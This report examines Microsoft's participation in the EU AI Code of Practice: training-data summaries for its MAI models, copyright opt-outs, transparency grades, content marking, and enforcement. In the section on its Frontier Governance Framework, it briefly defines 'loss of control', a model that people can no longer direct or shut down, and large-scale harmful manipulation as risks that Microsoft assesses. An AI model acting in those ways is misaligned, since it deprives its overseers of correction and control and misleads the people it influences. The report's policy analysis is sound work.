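The main legal benefit of signing is easier supervision. The European Commission (2025) says it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code. Companies that do not sign must explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code, and may get more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission may also reduce a company's fine if it has carried out its commitments under the Code. It promised that for the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith.

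The Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, and a company that follows the copyright chapter can still lose a copyright case. The Code does not cover banned or high-risk uses. A signatory can withdraw at any time, but the duties in the Act would still apply to it, including the duty to publish a summary of its training data, which Meta also has to do.

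### The decision to sign

On 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code was published, Microsoft's president Brad Smith told Reuters that the company was "likely" to sign but still had to read the documents, according to *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (Foo, 2025). Smith also welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry, which the campaign groups had criticised.

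Nanna-Louise Linde, Microsoft's vice-president for European government affairs, announced the decision on 31 July. She said Microsoft was signing to build trust in its models, support AI in Europe and show that it complies with EU law (CIO Dive, 2025). She added that the Act was "a complex regulation that would benefit from simplification". Microsoft was on the list of signatories that the European Commission published on 1 August. It was still on the list in September 2026, when the Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the full Code.

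Google had announced its signature a day before Microsoft did, but warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe and expose trade secrets. Meta refused to sign, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also argued that it would hold back advanced models in Europe and the European companies that wanted to build on them.

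Microsoft had made the same argument about scope in its lobby paper on an earlier draft. The Commission maintains that the Code adds no obligations to the Act. Meta has a point, because some measures, such as the 14-day deadline, are more specific than the law. But this objection is weaker against a voluntary code than it would be against binding rules, because a company that dislikes a measure can refuse to sign and propose another way of complying.

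Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It supported that chapter but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

Signing was probably an easy choice for Microsoft. It sells AI to European businesses that have their own compliance duties, so a public commitment helps its sales. Refusing would have meant more work with the regulator without removing any legal duty. The final text had also dropped or softened some measures Microsoft opposed.

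### Signing while asking for a simpler law

Microsoft can consistently follow the Act and ask lawmakers to simplify it. Linde made both points in the same sentence, and nothing in the Code stops signatories from lobbying. The two positions would conflict if Microsoft took credit for commitments in the Code while trying to remove the duties behind them. In the statement CIO Dive quoted, Linde did not say which parts of the Act she wanted to simplify, so it does not show whether Microsoft is doing this.

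Public evidence from the later debate over the Digital Omnibus doesn't settle it either. The Commission proposed changes to data-protection law as well as the AI Act, and Microsoft's clearest documented position concerns data protection. According to LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights*, Microsoft Germany lobbied for a narrower definition of personal data. DigitalEurope, a trade association that counts Microsoft as a member, wanted the definition to exclude pseudonymised data (data in which codes replace names and other direct identifiers) when the recipient cannot reasonably identify the people concerned. A narrower definition could make it easier to use such data for AI, but it would not change Microsoft's commitments under the Code.

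No Microsoft paper on the AI Act part of the Omnibus appears to be public. The postponement of the high-risk rules gives Microsoft more time, but it is not evidence that the company asked for the delay.

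## What Microsoft has published and changed since signing

Microsoft's signature covers its own general-purpose models, but not those it hosts for OpenAI and other companies. Its own models now include the MAI family, which its Microsoft AI division trains. The documents for these models list a Dublin subsidiary, Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited, as the developer.

### Summaries, model cards and EU release dates

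Microsoft publishes two main documents about its MAI models: a summary of the training data and a model card describing the model itself. The *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* (2026), for example, explains how an image generator gradually turns random noise into a picture that matches a written prompt.

The Act would require Microsoft to publish a public summary of training content even if it had not signed the Code. The summary must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, which is mandatory according to the Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. Most of the documentation that the Code adds goes only to authorities or customers, so beyond the model cards, outsiders can see little of how Microsoft carries out these commitments.

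In its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft claimed to be "among the first providers" to release a general-purpose model in the EU under the Code. The model was MAI-Image-1, an image generator, and Microsoft published both documents for it. The claim is plausible. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said in early November 2025 that the model would reach EU users "soon", according to AIChief's *Microsoft Unveils MAI-Image-1, Its First In-House AI Image Generator* (2025). Microsoft says it published the data summary before a California law on training data took effect in January 2026. In December 2025, the think tank Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that it had seen no meaningful summaries for new models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral. But Microsoft does not give the date of the EU release or say which providers came before it.

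Some later models reached the EU well after other markets. On 2 June 2026 Microsoft released a coding model in the EU that depended on its general reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) described MAI-Thinking-1 as "coming soon to the EU". It arrived on 12 August, when Microsoft opened a public preview, according to *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026). The table gives the dates from the data summaries, including Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2* (2026), *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.5* (2026) and *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.6 / 2.6-Flash* (2026).

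| Model | First release | EU release |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Image-2 | 19 March 2026 | "Coming soon" as of 19 March |
| MAI-Image-2.5 | 2 June 2026 | "Coming soon" as of 31 May |
| MAI-Code-1-Flash | 2 June 2026 | 2 June 2026 |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 2 June 2026 | 12 August 2026 |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | 14 August 2026 | 4 September 2026 |

Microsoft's documentation for MAI-Thinking-1 improved before the EU release. Microsoft's *MAI-thinking-1 model card*, written for the earlier private preview, has "The provider has not supplied this information" in the fields for the data summary, acceptable use policy and supported languages. The August entry in Microsoft's model catalogue, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), is more useful to a business with its own duties under the Act. It warns customers not to rely on the model alone for decisions on matters such as employment or credit.

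### What a rightsholder can learn about MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) is dated 12 August, the day the model reached the EU market. For the amount of text, Microsoft ticked the template's highest range, "more than 10 trillion tokens". Its June technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), had given exact figures of 30 trillion tokens for the main training phase and another 3.55 trillion for the next.

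| Source of data | What Microsoft discloses | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | GitHub's public repositories, Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages | Names of any others |
| Licensed and other private data | It acquired text under confidential agreements | Suppliers, works and amounts |
| Web crawling | Its crawler, Bingbot, collected pages from February 2024 to December 2025 | Names of the websites |
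| User data | It used conversations from consumer Copilot users who had not opted out | Number of users or conversations |
| Synthetic data | Internal versions of its own models generated it | Amount |

Suppose a Spanish newspaper wants to know whether Microsoft used its articles. It can learn from the summary that the training data included news sites and a significant volume of Spanish text, but not whether its own site was among them. The template has a field for the most relevant domain names, but Microsoft used it to describe the types of site in the top 10%. The newspaper's server logs may show visits from Bingbot, but Microsoft uses that crawler for both search and model training. If a database company had sold the newspaper's archive to Microsoft, the summary would not reveal the sale.

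EU copyright law generally lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rightsholder has opted out by reserving that right. Microsoft says that its crawlers respect robots.txt and certain tags on web pages, and that it excludes paywalled content. It also checks robots.txt when it accesses crawled pages for training, so it may catch some sites that opted out after the crawl. But a newspaper that blocks Bingbot will probably lose visibility in Bing's search results, so it has to rely on the tags if it wants to stay in search while refusing training.

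Common Crawl complicates this, because a separate organisation collects its pages. The template includes a question about opt-outs that outside data suppliers have honoured, but Microsoft's answer describes only Bing's crawlers. A publisher that blocked Bingbot but not Common Crawl's crawler therefore cannot tell from this answer whether Microsoft excluded its pages.

The use of Common Crawl also led to a dispute over Microsoft's marketing. The company had said it trained the MAI models only on "enterprise grade, clean and commercially licensed data", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed web data*. However, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out from the technical report that Microsoft's own crawl covered about 1.2 trillion web pages, which filtering reduced to 794 billion. Training on unlicensed pages can be legal in the EU, but Microsoft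 still called the data "appropriately licensed" in its August catalogue entry, which could mislead a customer.

Some of the answers in the summary look careless. Microsoft describes a text-only model but lists images among its public data. It also says it collected data as late as July 2026, a month after the model's first release. It may have trained the model further before the EU launch, but it does not explain the date. Microsoft answers the question about whether it used personal data only by saying that it follows applicable laws and best practices. Its answer about removing illegal content is much the same, although its technical report describes filters for piracy, adult material and personal information.

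The summary gives more detail about user data than the technical report does. Microsoft wrote in the report that it generally did not use data from its products for pre-training, the first and largest phase of training. It discloses in the summary that it used Copilot conversations in later training. Microsoft says it removed identifying information and used users' messages as prompts, but did not train the model to copy Copilot's logged replies.

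### How outside researchers graded an earlier summary

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, evaluates the summaries that providers publish. AIAL's *MAI-Image-2* (2026), dated 21 July, gives Microsoft's summary for the image generator of the same name a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

The researchers scored each part of the summary on six measures: four for transparency (clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness) and two for usefulness (accessibility and comprehension). AIAL considers a summary useful if it helps people understand the training process and act on the information where necessary. For instance, a rightsholder might want to object to the use of a work.

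| Part of the summary | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Document as a whole | 85% | 82% |
| General information | 71% | 79% |
| Public datasets | 30% | 44% |
| Private datasets | 89% | 100% |
| Crawled data | 80% | 40% |
| User data | 100% | Not scored |
| Synthetic and other data | 65% | Not scored |
| Data processing | 75% | 26% |
| Overall | 70% | 46% |

Public datasets scored lowest for transparency. Microsoft named only one large one, Wikipedia. Data processing, which covers opt-outs and illegal content, scored lowest for usefulness. The summary for MAI-Thinking-1 repeats that section's sentence about illegal content word for word. It names three large public datasets, so it might do better on transparency about them, but it has much the same problems with crawled data and processing.

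A high score does not necessarily mean that Microsoft disclosed much. Its answers on private datasets scored 100% for usefulness even though it named no suppliers, probably because the template asks for names only when they are already public. The low scores may be for a document that Microsoft published before the Act required it, since the summary that AIAL graded still listed the EU release as "coming soon".

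Microsoft's grades are close to those of other providers. In AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (7 August 2026), average grades were mostly C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* later counted 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to lack one. AIAL's page on MAI-Image-2 does not include a reply from Microsoft.

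### Marking AI-made content and testing image models

To mark AI-made content as Article 50 requires, Microsoft attaches metadata in a format called C2PA, which gives a verifiable record of where a file came from, and adds a watermark to the content itself. Taking a screenshot removes the metadata but may leave the watermark intact.

In its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft wrote of "scaling readiness" to mark content across relevant products, but did not list which products already did so. Some products also have visible labels. For example, Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails for a user, tells recipients that AI helped write them. A visible label may not meet the separate requirement for a mark that software can detect. Microsoft says its disclosure work takes account of the EU's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which is separate from the Code it signed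 in July 2025.

Microsoft has also described how it tests its image models, which matters for the new ban on AI-made intimate images and child abuse material. Microsoft first tested MAI-Image-1 without safety filters and found it could produce some harmful images. Microsoft then added filters and made them stricter about images of children, accepting that they would block some harmless requests. For MAI-Image-2, reviewers checked more than 2,000 images and found very few potentially harmful ones. Microsoft does not give a failure rate for either model or report a specific test for sexual images of real people, which the ban also covers.

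### The Frontier Governance Framework

Microsoft's policy on dangerous AI capabilities grew out of voluntary commitments that it and 15 other AI companies made in May 2024. The first version, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), covered three capabilities: helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and completing expert-level work autonomously.

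Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) adds loss of control and harmful manipulation. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Harmful manipulation means a model can strategically distort people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale.

Microsoft first tests its most advanced models on difficult benchmarks for general abilities such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. It repeats these tests at several stages of development and then at least every six months. If a model shows frontier capabilities, Microsoft tests it directly for dangerous capabilities. Testers try to bring out the model's full abilities, for example by fine-tuning it or giving it tools, and rate each capability as low, medium, high or critical.

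Microsoft rates a model's autonomy as medium if it can do software tasks that would take a person a few hours but needs help with complex errors. It rates autonomy as high if the model can independently complete a range of tasks that would take a person several days. Microsoft can release models with low or medium ratings under its ordinary rules. For higher ratings, it must add safeguards until the risk falls to medium or below. It promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot reduce a risk enough.

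Microsoft has not set such thresholds for loss of control or harmful manipulation, and says it is still researching how to test for both and how much risk to accept. The Code's safety chapter requires signatories with systemic-risk models to assess both risks and set criteria for acceptable risk. If Microsoft has such a model, its framework appears to fall short of the Code on both.

The new version also explains when Microsoft brings in outside evaluators. Internal experts independent of the development team make that decision, and outsiders may either test a model themselves or review Microsoft's tests. In its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft said it had worked over the past year with ten firms on general AI risks and with eight firms and government institutes on severe risks such as biological weapons. These figures don't measure how much access the outsiders had to each model.

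Employees can report concerns about the framework anonymously, and Microsoft says it protects them from retaliation. Crampton must review any change to the company's practices under the framework before Microsoft adopts it. Microsoft then has 30 days to publish material revisions.

The Code was one reason for the update, but Microsoft also cites new laws in California and New York in the change log, so it might have made many of the same changes without signing. Microsoft wrote in the transparency report that the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". By that account, the update mainly gave outsiders more information about what Microsoft was already doing.

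Microsoft does not say in its data summary whether MAI-Thinking-1 is a model with systemic risk, to which the Code's main safety commitments would apply. The technical report provides enough information for a rough estimate, using the same formula as for fine-tuning. The model has almost a trillion parameters but uses only 34.7 billion for each token, so the calculation is:

6 × 34.7 billion × 33.55 trillion ≈ 7 × 10^24 operations

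This estimate is about 70% of the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. It leaves out reinforcement learning, a later phase in which the model attempts tasks and learns from feedback. Microsoft ran thousands of steps of reinforcement learning, and if they added more than about 43% to the estimate, the model would cross the threshold.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, who founded a firm that represents AI providers in the EU, writes that supervision had been "very cooperative" before August, but that the Office now expects providers to have their documentation ready. The Office has also opened channels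 for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on other companies' models.

Mätzler describes the recipients only as providers of general-purpose models. Microsoft is one, but he does not say whether it received a request. If it did, the questions could reveal how the AI Office classifies Microsoft's models, because providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their extra duties.
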